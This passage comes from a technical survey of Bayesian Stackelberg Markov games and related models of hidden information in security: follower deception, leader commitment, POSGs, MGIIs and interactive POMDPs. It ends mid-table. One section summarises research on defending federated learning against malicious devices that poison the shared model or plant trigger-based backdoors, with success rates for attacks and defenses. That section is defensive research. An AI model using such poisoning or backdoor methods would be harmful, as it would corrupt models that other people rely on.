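Each type does better by imitating the other. Type 1 loses nothing by imitating type 2, because at $p = 3/4$ it is indifferent between the targets. Type 2 loses 1.25 at the first step and gains 0.83 at every later one, so imitation is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.6.

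The leader ends up with the wrong policy against each type. Against type 1, which attacks A, it guards A only a third of the time and loses 2.67 a step. Against type 2, which attacks B, it guards A three quarters of the time and loses 1.5 a step. On average it gets −2.08 at every step after the first, compared with −1.25 if it had never updated. Including the first step, its discounted average is −1.92.

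The leader can't fix this by reversing how it interprets the signals. If it took an attack on A as a sign of type 2, type 1 would attack A first and type 2 would attack B first, so each would again face the policy meant for the other.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows the same problem in a similar game, where a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher of unknown type raids one. One type of poacher raises its payoff from 0 to 1 by behaving like the other type. In another example, a leader that allows for deception gets 0.5, while the payoff of one that ignores it can be arbitrarily close to zero. Deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like cooperating persuades the leader to cooperate, and both end up better off.

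Other researchers have studied leaders that try to learn the follower's payoffs. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), the follower acts on false payoffs, chosen so that the leader learns the equilibrium the follower likes best. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), a follower who knows the leader's rewards can steer a leader whose learning algorithm would work well against an honest opponent. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning methods that tolerate replies slightly worse than the follower's best one. These methods require the follower to be less patient than the leader, as *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* points out, whereas a BSMG assumes that both discount the future equally.

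In Gan and colleagues' model, imitators must keep acting like the type they imitate even after the leader has chosen its strategy. In the two-target example, imitation is beneficial because the leader stops watching after one step. If the imitation had to continue, neither type would gain from it. Type 1 would get a total of 2.08 by continuing to attack B, compared with 3.75 by being honest. Type 2 would get 1.25 by continuing to attack A, compared with 4.17 by being honest.

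### Committing to a way of learning

A leader can do better by announcing how it will respond to everything the attacker might do. For example, it could guard A with probability 0.64 until the first attack on A, and with probability 0.75 from then on.

Type 1 then gets 4.08 in total if it attacks A at once and 3.90 if it attacks B first and A second. Type 2 gets 6.40 if it always attacks B and 6.36 if it attacks A at the first step. So neither type gains by imitating the other. The leader's discounted average is −1.09 against type 1 and −1.28 against type 2, or −1.18 overall, which is slightly better than the −1.25 it gets by ignoring history. The rule works because it makes little use of what the leader learns. A leader that is certain it faces type 2 would like to lower $p$ to 1/3, but promising to do so would give type 1 a reason to imitate type 2.

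As the last section explained, committing to a rule like this does not require the leader to reason about beliefs about beliefs. Considering such rules also cannot leave the leader worse off, because one of them is to ignore history. The difficulty is that there are so many of them. With two targets and ten steps, a full policy needs a separate probability for each of 1,023 possible histories, while a stationary policy needs only one probability.

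*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* studies this kind of commitment in general. A follower keeps one private type for a fixed number of rounds, and the leader commits to a rule that turns the follower's past actions into the leader's next mixed strategy. The paper starts from a well-known result about pricing, which it calls the No Learning Theorem. If a seller faces the same buyer every day, and the buyer is patient and knows the seller's rule, the seller can't earn more by learning what the buyer will pay than by charging the best single-day price every day.

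The paper argues that pricing is an exception. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value an item at 8, 35 or 96. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 a day on average, and learning can't improve on it. Now suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, or pick among these at random. The best fixed policy earns 23.3 a day on average. Over two days, the seller can earn an average of 26.2 a day by charging 61 on the first day, then keeping that price if the buyer accepts or switching to a random price that averages 35 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 could refuse on the first day to get the lower price on the second, but would lose more than they gained.

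In another example, a leader that learns over two rounds averages 5.38 a round, while the best fixed strategy averages 5.17. A leader that knew the follower's type from the start, but used a fixed strategy against each type, would also average 5.17. The learning leader does better because it commits in advance to a more generous strategy in the second round, so one type accepts a lower payoff in the first.

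The paper proves that when the followers' payoffs are random, under mild conditions, the probability that learning is useful approaches 1 as the number of types grows. This result applies to a leader that wants the best average result for a given prior. Under certain assumptions, a leader that instead wants the best guarantee against every possible distribution can do no better than a fixed policy.

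Finding the best dynamic policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A simpler approach is to learn only during the first few rounds and then settle on a strategy. In the paper's simulations, this approach consistently did better than a policy with a Markov structure. A leader using it resembles the naive leader in the two-target example, except that this leader chooses its rule knowing that the follower will try to exploit it.

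Gan and colleagues propose that the leader instead commit to a menu, with one strategy for each type the follower might claim to be. The follower picks a strategy by acting like the corresponding type. The best menu that gives the follower no reason to imitate another type is never worse for the leader than the best single strategy. In the poaching game, it gives the ranger a payoff of about 0.25, compared with 0. The ranger nudges one type of poacher towards the area that type would not normally raid, which reduces the ranger's payoff only slightly but makes that type much less attractive to imitate. Even approximating the best menu is hard when there are many types, but the computation is manageable for a fixed number of types.

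### If the leader can't bind itself

The rule in the two-target example works only if the leader sticks to it. Under that rule, type 1 attacks A immediately, so an attack on B at the first step proves that the attacker is type 2. The leader would then want to switch from 0.64 to 1/3. But if type 1 expects this switch, it will attack B first, and the leader will be in the same position the naive leader started in.

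Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. A worker who expects the boss to raise the quota after high output has a reason to work slowly. The boss would like to promise not to raise the quota, but the worker has no reason to believe such a promise.

Without a binding rule, the leader and attacker are playing a signalling game, in which the attacker's actions matter partly because of what the leader will infer from them. In the two-target example, the leader prefers $p = 3/4$ if it thinks the attacker is type 1 with probability above 1/3, and $p = 1/3$ if that probability is lower. Suppose type 2 always attacks B at the first step, and type 1 does so half the time to disguise itself as type 2. By Bayes' rule, an attack on B then lowers the probability of type 1 from 1/2 to exactly 1/3, which gives the leader no reason to switch from $p = 3/4$. If type 1 disguised itself less often,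 an attack on B would be stronger evidence of type 2, and the leader would switch to $p = 1/3$. Type 1 would then want to disguise itself more often, so the leader would again have to reason about what type 1 expects it to believe.

### Tracking a shared belief

*Sequential decomposition of stochastic Stackelberg games* (Vasal, 2020) gives a method for games in which types may change gradually. Each player's next type depends on the current types and actions. Persistent types, which never change, and redrawn types, which do not depend on the current type, are special cases. The leader may have private information too, and there may be several followers.

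All the players see one another's actions, so they can share one belief about the private types and update it by Bayes' rule. Vasal treats this shared belief as the state of the game and works backwards from the last step. For every possible belief, the method finds a strategy for the leader and replies for the followers that are consistent with each other. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the number of full strategies grows double exponentially. Each step is still hard to compute because it must cover infinitely many possible beliefs. Vasal proves that the method finds any equilibrium of this kind that exists, but not that one always exists.

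Vasal's equilibrium also involves a weaker form of commitment, because the leader's strategy must be optimal after every possible history. This rules out promises the leader would later regret. The rule of guarding A with probability 0.64 until the first attack on A violates this requirement, because after an attack on B the leader would rather guard A with probability 1/3. If the leader can bind itself to such a rule, Vasal's method may therefore give it less value than it could get.

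Vasal illustrates the method with a small security game that has a persistent attacker type and a discount factor of 0.6. The computed strategies never randomize, and they change abruptly at particular beliefs. The lack of randomizing is surprising for a Stackelberg leader, because against one of the two types the payoffs are almost the same as in Conitzer's game from the first section, where the leader gains by randomizing. A leader certain that it faced this type could get 3.67 per step by playing its first action with probability two thirds, but no more than 3 without randomizing.

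### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker with a fixed intent that the defender doesn't know. One attacker might want payment details, while another wants to shut down machinery. The attacker's gain is always the defender's loss. The attacker and defender both see the state and each other's past actions, but neither sees the payoffs during play. They act simultaneously, which in a zero-sum game gives the same result as the defender committing first, because a defender that plays its best mixed strategy loses nothing by announcing it.

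Games with private information can require the full belief hierarchy, but this one does not, because the attacker knows everything the defender knows. The attacker can instead track a single probability distribution, the one that someone would hold over its possible intents if they knew its strategy but not its intent. The value of the game then depends only on the state and that distribution, and Zhang and colleagues compute this value one step at a time.

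The defender can't use the same calculation, because Bayes' rule requires knowing how often each kind of attacker takes each action, and the defender doesn't know the attacker's strategy. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adapting an idea from earlier work on repeated games. They construct a second game, called the dual game, in which the attacker chooses its own intent and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. Instead of a belief, the defender keeps a list of these bonuses, one for each intent, and updates it after every step using only the attacker's action and the new state. A strategy that is optimal for the defender in the dual game, with suitable starting bonuses, is also optimal in the original game.

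Zhang and colleagues tested an approximate version of this method on randomly generated attack graphs with 6 to 10 nodes. The largest had 64 states and 676 actions for each player. They compared a defender that used the method, and so kept learning during play, with one that inferred the attacker's goals from past attacks and then treated them as settled. Attackers earned less on average against the defender that kept learning. Zhang and colleagues think this is because an attacker eventually has to pursue its goals, which reveals its intent.

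That should reassure defenders whose losses equal the attacker's gains, but many BSMGs don't have this property. In the two-target example, type 1 values A three times as much as B, while the leader values A only twice as much as B, so the dual game offers no guarantee.

### Learning a policy that is quick to adapt

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a BSMG to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared machine learning model without handing over their data. Each device sends its proposed changes to the model to a server, which combines them. Malicious devices can send changes that ruin the model or plant a backdoor, which makes the model mislabel any input containing a certain trigger. The server is the leader, the state is the current model, and the attacker's type describes its goal, method and settings. The server's actions are ways of combining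 the changes and cleaning up the resulting model.

The same attackers may be present throughout training, so their behavior reveals information about their type. Li and colleagues object that the usual BSMG equilibrium prepares for the average attacker and makes no use of this information. They propose a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses a starting policy that it will then adjust. Let $w$ stand for the parameters of the starting policy and $\tau$ for a record of play. The leader solves

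$$\max_w \; \sum_i \theta(i)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ J^{\mathcal D}\big(w + \eta \hat\nabla J^{\mathcal D}(\tau),\; \phi_i^*\big) \Big],$$

where $J^{\mathcal D}$ is the leader's expected total reward, $\hat\nabla J^{\mathcal D}(\tau)$ is an estimate of how to change $w$ to increase it, and $\eta$ is the size of the change. Each type's policy $\phi_i^*$ is its best reply to the adjusted policy. The leader is thus committing to a way of learning, but a much simpler one than a separate instruction for every history.

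The server first trains a starting policy in simulation against attackers drawn from the prior, then adjusts it for a fixed number of rounds during real training. Li and colleagues found that both stages were necessary. They also prove that their algorithm gets close to a point where neither side can gain much from a small change in its policy. The proof requires, among other things, that the defender's losses be proportional to the attacker's gains, and the two-target example doesn't meet this condition.

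The experiments used 100 devices and two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The most detailed results are for a simpler version of the method that trains only against attackers that follow a fixed script. On CIFAR-10, this version faced two attacks at once, one to ruin the model and one to plant a backdoor. The model's accuracy averaged 69%, and the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. Against a harder combination of attacks, accuracy was again 69%, but the backdoor worked 21% of the time. With the most accurate competing defense, accuracy was 70%, but the backdoor worked 76% of the time.

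The simpler version adjusted slowly to an unfamiliar adaptive attack on MNIST and failed to adjust on CIFAR-10. The full method, which trains against adaptive attackers, handled both. Against a scripted attack it had never seen, it also did nearly as well as a version trained on that attack.

Backdoors were harder to remove. The full method removed them if the server knew both the trigger and the label the attacker wanted. If the server didn't know the label, the defense was unstable because it sometimes protected the wrong label. If the server didn't know the trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. Results improved considerably when the server tried to reconstruct the trigger and the devices' data during training.

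Li and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could mislead the server while it was adjusting. In their algorithm, the server first adjusts its policy to an attacker, and the attacker then learns its best reply to the adjusted policy, treating that policy as fixed. No attacker practices behaving like another type during the adjustment to face a weaker defense afterwards, the tactic both types used to beat the naive leader in the two-target example.

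## Comparing the model with richer models of hidden information

In a BSMG, the only hidden information is the follower's type, which the leader doesn't know. Real defenders often lack other information too. For example, a defender may not know which machines an intruder already controls, and the intruder may not know which alarms it has set off. Game theorists have richer models for such cases, but Sengupta and Kambhampati say these scale too poorly to be widely used in computer security. Their description of the BSMG as a special case of two of these models is only partly right.

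### Partially observable stochastic games

The most general of these models is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), a Markov game in which the players need not see the state. Instead, each player receives a private signal after every step, such as an alarm. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define a POSG as the list

$$\big(I,\; S,\; b_0,\; \{A_i\},\; \{O_i\},\; P,\; \{R_i\}\big).$$

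Here $I$ is the set of players, $S$ is the set of states, and $b_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. Player $i$ has actions $A_i$, possible signals $O_i$ and payoffs $R_i$. If the players take the joint action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s', o \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the players receive the signals $o$. In an ordinary Markov game, every player's signal is the state.

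A POSG with one player is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The player can keep a probability distribution over the states instead of remembering everything it has seen, because the distribution contains all the relevant information. The player updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each signal and plans as if the distribution were the state.

This no longer works when there is a second player. Player 1's best action depends on what player 2 will do, which depends on signals that only player 2 has seen. So player 1 needs a belief about player 2's private history as well as about the state. For example, a quiet night on a network might mean that there is no intruder, or that an intruder noticed an alarm last week and is lying low. MacDermed and Isbell, in *Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs*, point out that a game may seem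 to behave differently when it returns to an earlier state, because the other players' beliefs have changed. As a result, it may be impossible to shorten a player's list of past signals without losing relevant information.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly. A plan has to specify an action now and a further plan for each signal that might follow. If a player has $|Q_t|$ plans that cover $t$ steps, then

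$$|Q_{t+1}| = |A|\,|Q_t|^{|O|}.$$

A player with two actions and two signals has 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. By contrast, a player with two actions in each of ten visible states has 1,024 deterministic stationary policies, however long the game lasts.

Complexity results confirm that the problem is hard. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, study how hard it is to decide whether a team has a strategy with a positive expected reward. If all the players cooperate, this question is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. If teams compete, the question is complete for a class that is thought to be harder, in which the computer can also get instant answers to NP problems.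 Allen, in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, reaches the same result for any game between two competing teams, under one interpretation of rational competition.

These results apply to games with a fixed number of steps. If the game never ends, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it exactly in every case. Researchers therefore look for solutions close to optimal.

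### Solving a POSG exactly

Bernstein, Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein found a way to solve short POSGs without listing every plan. They define a player's belief as a probability distribution over the current state and the other players' remaining plans. The other players' plans thus become part of the state, and their past signals matter only through what they will do next. The algorithm starts with the last step and works backwards:

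1. For each player, build every plan that begins with one action and continues with a surviving shorter plan after each signal.
2. Calculate what each plan earns in every state against every combination of the other players' plans.
3. Delete any plan that the player could drop without doing worse under any belief.
4. Repeat the deletions until none are left to make, because removing one player's plans can make another player's plans unnecessary.

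Bernstein and colleagues tested this on two radio nodes that share a channel. Each node decides whether to send a message, and the messages collide if both send at once. The nodes earn 1 for each message that gets through. With two gigabytes of memory, a program that never deleted plans could handle three steps but not four, because at four steps it would have to value each node's 32,768 plans against 32,768 others in five states, more than five billion numbers per node. The new algorithm handled four steps and kept only about 1% of the plans. When both nodes start with a message to send, its best pair of plans earns 3.89 out of a possible 4.

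The algorithm finds an optimal solution when the players cooperate, but when their interests differ, it leaves a set of surviving plans without selecting one.

The algorithm is also unsuitable for a leader that can commit. In Conitzer's game from the first section, Up is better for the leader than Down whatever the follower does, so the algorithm would delete Down. But the leader's best commitment is to play Down half the time, and deleting Down would reduce the leader's payoff from 2.5 to 1.

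### Replacing private histories with a shared belief

Another approach is to separate what everyone knows from what each player knows privately. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines a public belief, the distribution over the state and the players' private information given what everyone knows. If this belief doesn't depend on which strategies the players use, they can treat it as the state of an ordinary Markov game. In that game, each player's move is a rule that assigns an action to every piece of private information the player might have. But private histories keep getting longer, so a game that never ends can't be solved exactly.

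*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) gives conditions under which players who share some of their information can solve a POSG in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

*Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) also simplifies the problem, by approximating one large game between cooperating robots as a series of small Bayesian games. A rule of thumb estimates the value of play after each small game, so the quality of the solution depends on that estimate.

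MacDermed and Isbell limit how many beliefs a player can hold. After each step, every player sorts its possible histories into a fixed number of groups, and it can't later tell apart two histories in the same group. The players choose the groups as part of their plan, so they can keep the distinctions that matter most. This turns a cooperative POSG into a POMDP with a huge number of actions. With two actions and ten groups, each player has 1,024 strategies at every step, and two players have more than a million combinations. The algorithm beat all existing ones on all but one of the standard benchmarks for games without a last step. But it requires players to share the same payoffs, so it can't be used for games between attackers and defenders.

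### Markov games of incomplete information

Liam MacDermed, Charles Isbell and Lora Weiss proposed a model in 2011 that also works for players with different payoffs, the Markov game of incomplete information (MGII). Mac Dermed (2013), in *Value methods for efficiently solving stochastic games of complete and incomplete information*, presents it as a way to help solve partially observable games. An MGII is a POSG with one restriction, which Naveen, Altman and Kumar (2015), in *Competitive Selection of Ephemeral Relays in Wireless Networks*, set out for two players. For any two signals $u$ and $v$ that player 2 might have received at the previous step,

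$$P(o_2' \mid s', s, o_1', o_1, o_2 = u) \;=\; P(o_2' \mid s', s, o_1', o_1, o_2 = v),$$

where a prime marks the current step. In words, player 2's old signal does not help predict its new one, given the old and new states and player 1's own signals. The same must hold with the players reversed.

Naveen and colleagues apply the model to two wireless nodes that are each waiting to pass on a message. Relays wake up one at a time, each offering the two nodes different rewards. A node sees the relay's location and its own reward, but not the other node's, and then either competes for the relay or waits for a better one. Each relay's rewards are independent of earlier ones, so the restriction holds automatically, and a node only has to consider what reward its rival might get from the current relay. They prove that this one-step game has an equilibrium in which each node competes if its reward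 is above a threshold. In a related simulation where both nodes saw both rewards, the equilibria were only slightly better than ignoring the rival, even when the nodes were just moderately far apart.

The restriction means that a player's current signal can serve as its type, so the players face a Bayesian game at every step. They no longer need a distribution over entire histories. They still need a shared distribution $\mu$ over the state and everyone's current signals, which they update after each step:

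$$\mu'(s', o') = \sum_{s,\,o} \mu(s, o)\; P\big(s', o' \mid s, o, \pi(o)\big).$$

Here $\pi(o)$ denotes the actions the players' strategies prescribe for the signals $o$. Unlike a list of past signals, $\mu$ never gets longer. With four states and three possible signals for each of two players, it consists of 36 probabilities. An MGII is therefore equivalent to a fully observed Markov game whose state is $\mu$. This game is still hard to solve, because $\mu$ can take infinitely many values and the players must choose an action for every signal they might have received.

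The players also have to know one another's strategies to update $\mu$. Teammates can agree on their strategies in advance, but opponents have to work them out from the equilibrium. An MGII therefore handles beliefs about beliefs much as Harsanyi's common prior does, by giving all the players one distribution from which to derive those beliefs.

### Stopping the hierarchy at a finite level

Other researchers keep the belief hierarchy but cut it off. In the interactive POMDP, developed by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi, one player plans against models of the others. A level-0 player has beliefs only about the state and treats the other players as noise. A level-1 player has beliefs about the state and about which level-0 player it faces, and so on. For a player at level $l$, the set of things to have beliefs about is

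$$IS_l = S \times M_{l-1},$$

where $M_{l-1}$ is the set of possible models of the other player at the level below. The method gives one player's best plan and does not look for an equilibrium.

The answer can depend heavily on how many levels of reasoning the modeller includes. The table below uses the simultaneous version of the two-target example, with equally likely types. It starts with an attacker who assumes that the leader guards each target half the time, and each later row gives the best reply to the row above it.

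| Level | Player | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | Type 1 attacks A, type 2 attacks B |
| 2 | Leader | Always guards A |
| 3 | Attacker | Both types attack B |
| 4 | Leader | Always guards B |
| 5 | Attacker | Both types attack A |
| 6 | Leader | Always guards A |

From here the replies repeat forever. A level-4 leader loses nothing if the attacker is at level 3, but loses 4 if the attacker is at level 5. A leader that commits to guarding A with probability 3/4 loses at most 1.5 on average, whatever the attacker does. MacDermed and Isbell likewise criticize methods that cut off nested beliefs, because the next level might change the outcome dramatically.

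Interactive POMDPs also become harder to solve as the number of players grows. *Scalable Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Multiagent Systems* (Sonu, 2015) reduces the computation needed for problems with the right structure, for example where it matters how many players take an action but not which ones. The method solved problems with thousands of players in under six hours.

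Kets instead cuts off the hierarchy by limiting which distinctions a player can make. Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, in *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*, explain this with a robot and a human who collect food together. The human may dislike working with robots. Suppose the robot can't distinguish between two types of human. Both types are sure they don't mind robots, but one thinks the robot believes this and the other thinks the robot believes the opposite. The robot can have a belief about the human's payoffs and about what the human believes those payoffs are. It can't have a third-order belief, because that would require telling the two types apart.

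A player with limited depth of reasoning can work out its expected payoff only if the types it cannot tell apart behave in the same way. Kets therefore requires each player's strategy to be "comprehensible" to the others. These players can still reason about some higher-order events, because, as Kets (2012) notes in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, some of those events follow from lower-order ones.

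Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend this idea to games with many steps, which they call Bayesian Markov games. The players see the state and one another's past actions. A player's type includes its beliefs, up to a fixed depth, about the payoffs and the other players' types. The players update these beliefs after every action. In equilibrium, every type plays a best reply at every step, and every strategy is comprehensible to the other players.

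Some Bayesian Markov games have no such equilibrium. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't see this as much of a limitation, since some equilibria are simply too complicated for players with limited reasoning. But the computation is also expensive. Their method considers only probabilities that are multiples of some step size $\tau$, and the time it takes to check best replies is at most proportional to

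$$|N|\,(1/\tau)^{|A|\,|\Theta|\,|N|\,H}$$

for $|N|$ players, $|A|$ actions, $|\Theta|$ types and $H$ steps. With two of each and a step size of 0.1, this comes to $2 \times 10^{16}$. Starting with the last step and discarding plans that fail there reduces the work. In Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi (2016), in *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types*, the test problems were food collection and a shared radio channel, both of which involve cooperation.

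The main argument for the richer models is that people seem to reason about each other's beliefs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite experiments in which people did so, but only to a low depth. A defender with good evidence about how its attackers think could use it in such a model. A BSMG doesn't need this evidence, because its attacker knows the defender's policy.

### When only one player lacks information

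A POSG is much easier to solve if one of two players knows everything the other knows, as the attacker did in Zhang and colleagues' game in the previous section. In such a one-sided POSG, a single belief replaces the full hierarchy of beliefs.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) describes one-sided information as a known source of tractable two-player games and extends the idea to a chain of command, where each player knows everything its subordinates know. Horák's *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* also develops methods for games with limited hidden information.

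Most of the firm results are for zero-sum games. *Markov games with incomplete information* (1997) studies games in which one player is never told the state. It shows that both players have optimal strategies and gives algorithms based on linear programming that find them in a finite number of steps. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) examines a hidden state that switches at random between two possibilities. The informed player has to decide how quickly to reveal the state, because acting on that information also reveals it to the opponent.

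A BSMG is one-sided too, since the follower knows its type and the leader doesn't. What distinguishes it from other one-sided games is how long the hidden information lasts. *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design* (2021) allows for every possibility by giving each player's type its own transition rule, with types that never change as a special case. In a simple version, the attacker keeps its type with probability $\rho$ after each step, and otherwise a new type is drawn from the prior. If the leader's belief after seeing an attack is $b'$, its belief about the next attacker is

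$$\rho\, b' + (1-\rho)\,\theta .$$

With $\rho = 0$, the type is redrawn at every step, so the leader always goes back to its prior. With $\rho = 1$, the type is persistent, so the leader keeps everything it has learned. For values in between, what the leader has learned becomes less informative with each step. If $\theta = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.6$ and the leader is certain that it has just faced type 1, it should assign probability 0.8 to facing type 1 at the next step. If that step reveals nothing about the type, the probability for the following step falls to 0.68.

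The modeller can use this to check how much redrawing is enough. In the two-target example, $p = 3/4$ is the leader's best commitment for a single step as long as the probability it assigns to type 1 is at least 1/3. With even prior odds, this probability never falls below $(1-\rho)/2$, whatever the leader has seen. So if attackers keep their type less than a third of the time, a leader that chose its best policy afresh at each step would always choose $p = 3/4$. Attackers would gain nothing by imitating each other, because the leader would never react.

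### Is a BSMG a special case of the other models?

Sengupta and Kambhampati write that a BSMG is a special case of both an MGII (which they call a Markov game with "imperfect" information) and a Bayesian Markov game, "with the added semantics of leader-follower interaction". They argue that the prior provides in advance what the players of those games would have to reason about.

For the MGII, this is right about the information. Let the leader's signal be the state, and let the follower's signal be the state and its own type. If the type is redrawn at every step, the probability of the next state $s'$ and the next type $j$ is

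$$P(s', j \mid s, i, a^{\mathcal D}, a^{i}) = \tau^{i}(s, a^{\mathcal D}, a^{i}, s')\;\theta_{s'}(j).$$

The last term does not contain the old type $i$, so the old type doesn't help predict the new one and the MGII restriction holds. Now suppose the leader's belief about the attacker it has just faced is $b'$. Its belief about the next attacker is

$$\sum_i b'(i)\,\theta_{s'}(j) = \theta_{s'}(j),$$

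because the probabilities $b'(i)$ add up to 1. In a general MGII, the players have to track the distribution $\mu$. Here they only need to know the state, which they can both see.

A persistent type violates the restriction, since the old type then predicts the new one perfectly. The modeller can avoid this by making the type part of the hidden state, but the leader then has to maintain a belief about that state and track everything it has learned about the attacker.

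The follower in an MGII is a single player whose type changes, so it values the next state at $\sum_j \theta_{s'}(j)\,V^j(s')$, an average over the types it might become. A follower in a BSMG instead plans as if its type will never change. The two models can therefore predict different attacks unless transitions are leader-controlled.

Commitment is a bigger difference than the phrase "added semantics" suggests. Players in an MGII choose their actions simultaneously, and the usual solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In the two-target example, that gives the leader −1.33, while commitment gives it −1.25 with the same types and prior. The modeller could build commitment into an MGII by adding an opening move in which the leader publicly chooses its entire policy and the state records the choice. But the leader would have infinitely many possible policies, so the game would need infinitely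 many states. A BSMG avoids this by changing the solution concept instead.

The comparison with Bayesian Markov games is weaker. In those games, the unknown payoffs are fixed for the whole game, and the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after every action without ever resetting them to a prior. A Bayesian Markov game is therefore a natural model of an attacker with a persistent type, but to include a BSMG it would need a rule for redrawing types. It also has no leader who commits to a strategy before the other players act.

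### Choosing a model

The table compares the models in their standard forms.

| Model | Who has private information? | Who sees the state? | Is the leader's policy known? | Does the type last? | What the players must track | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BSMG** | The follower | Both players | Yes | Not in the leader's calculations | The state | An NP-hard problem in each state |
| **One-sided POSG** | One player | At least the informed player | Not usually | It can | The other player's belief | Infinitely many possible beliefs; exact methods for some zero-sum games |
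| **MGII** | Any player | Possibly nobody | No | Only as part of the hidden state | One shared distribution over states and current signals | Infinitely many distributions; strategies grow exponentially with the number of signals |
| **Bayesian Markov game** | Every player | Every player | No | Yes | Beliefs up to a fixed depth | Exponential in players, types and steps; may have no equilibrium |
| **Interactive POMDP** | Every player | Possibly nobody | No | It can | Beliefs about the state and models of the others | Grows with the depth and the number of players |
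| **POSG** | Every player | Possibly nobody | No | It can | Private histories, or beliefs about the others' plans | NEXP-complete or harder; undecidable if the game never ends |

A modeller can choose between them by working through these questions in order:

1. **Is the leader bound to a policy that the follower knows?** If not, go to question 4.
2. **Do both players see the state, and does the follower know everything the leader knows?** If not, go to question 4.
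3. **Is the follower's type redrawn at every step?** If so, use a BSMG, but check the followers' replies if they can affect the next state. If the type sometimes lasts, work out how far the leader's belief could move. A BSMG may still be good enough if the best policy is the same across that range. Otherwise, consider committing to a rule that responds to past attacks.
4. **Does one player know everything the other knows?** If so, use a one-sided POSG. The available methods are strongest when the players' payoffs are exact opposites.
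5. **Do a player's old signals help predict its new ones, once the states and the other player's signals are known?** If not, use an MGII. If they do, adding the hidden information to the state may solve the problem.
6. **Is there good evidence about how deeply the opponent reasons?** If so, use an interactive POMDP, or a Bayesian Markov game if everyone sees the state. If not, the remaining choice is a full POSG, which the modeller can solve exactly only if it is very small and lasts a few steps.

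## Solving the game in a single state

The simplest BSMG is a one-step Bayesian Stackelberg game in which the leader knows the prior and every type's payoffs. (*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies a leader without this knowledge.) Even in this case, finding the leader's best policy becomes hard when there are many types.

### One type of follower

A linear program is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are weighted sums of the variables, and computers can solve large ones quickly. The leader's problem is not a linear program, because the leader's payoff can jump when a small change in policy makes the follower switch actions. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that assumes a reply from the follower, finds the best policy that produces it, and repeats this for every possible reply.

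Let $x_k$ be the probability that the leader takes action $k$. Let $R_{kj}$ and $C_{kj}$ be the payoffs to the leader and the follower when the follower replies with action $j$. For each $j$, the leader solves

$$\max_x \sum_k x_k R_{kj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k x_k C_{kj} \ge \sum_k x_k C_{kh} \;\text{ for every } h, \qquad \sum_k x_k = 1, \quad x_k \ge 0.$$

The first constraint keeps only the policies to which $j$ is a best reply. The leader then commits to the solution with the highest payoff.

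Two small linear programs solve Conitzer's game from the first section. The one for Left gives the leader a payoff of 1, and the one for Right gives 2.5, which the leader gets by mixing evenly.

Letchford (2013) explains in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* that a simpler method is unlikely, because zero-sum games are a special case and solving them is already equivalent to linear programming.

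### Several types

With several types, the leader has to assume a reply for each type, so it solves one linear program for every combination of replies. The two-target example has four combinations, because each of the two types can choose either target. The table shows the results for $\theta = 1/2$.

| Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Values of $p$ that produce these replies | Leader's payoff | Best result |
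|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $p \le 1/3$ | $4p - 4$ | −2.67 at $p = 1/3$ |
| A | B | $1/3 \le p \le 3/4$ | $p - 2$ | −1.25 at $p = 3/4$ |
| B | B | $p \ge 3/4$ | $-2p$ | −1.5 at $p = 3/4$ |
| B | A | None | | Infeasible |

The last program has no solution because type 1 attacks B only if $p$ is at least 3/4, and type 2 attacks A only if $p$ is at most 1/3. The best solution to the other three programs is the policy found earlier, $p = 3/4$.

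This method is equivalent to merging all the types into one follower, whose actions each consist of one reply for each type. Game theorists call this the Harsanyi transformation. Each payoff in the merged game is an average over the types, weighted by the prior. The cells below list the leader's payoff first, and each column heading gives type 1's target and then type 2's.

| | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
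|---|---|---|---|---|
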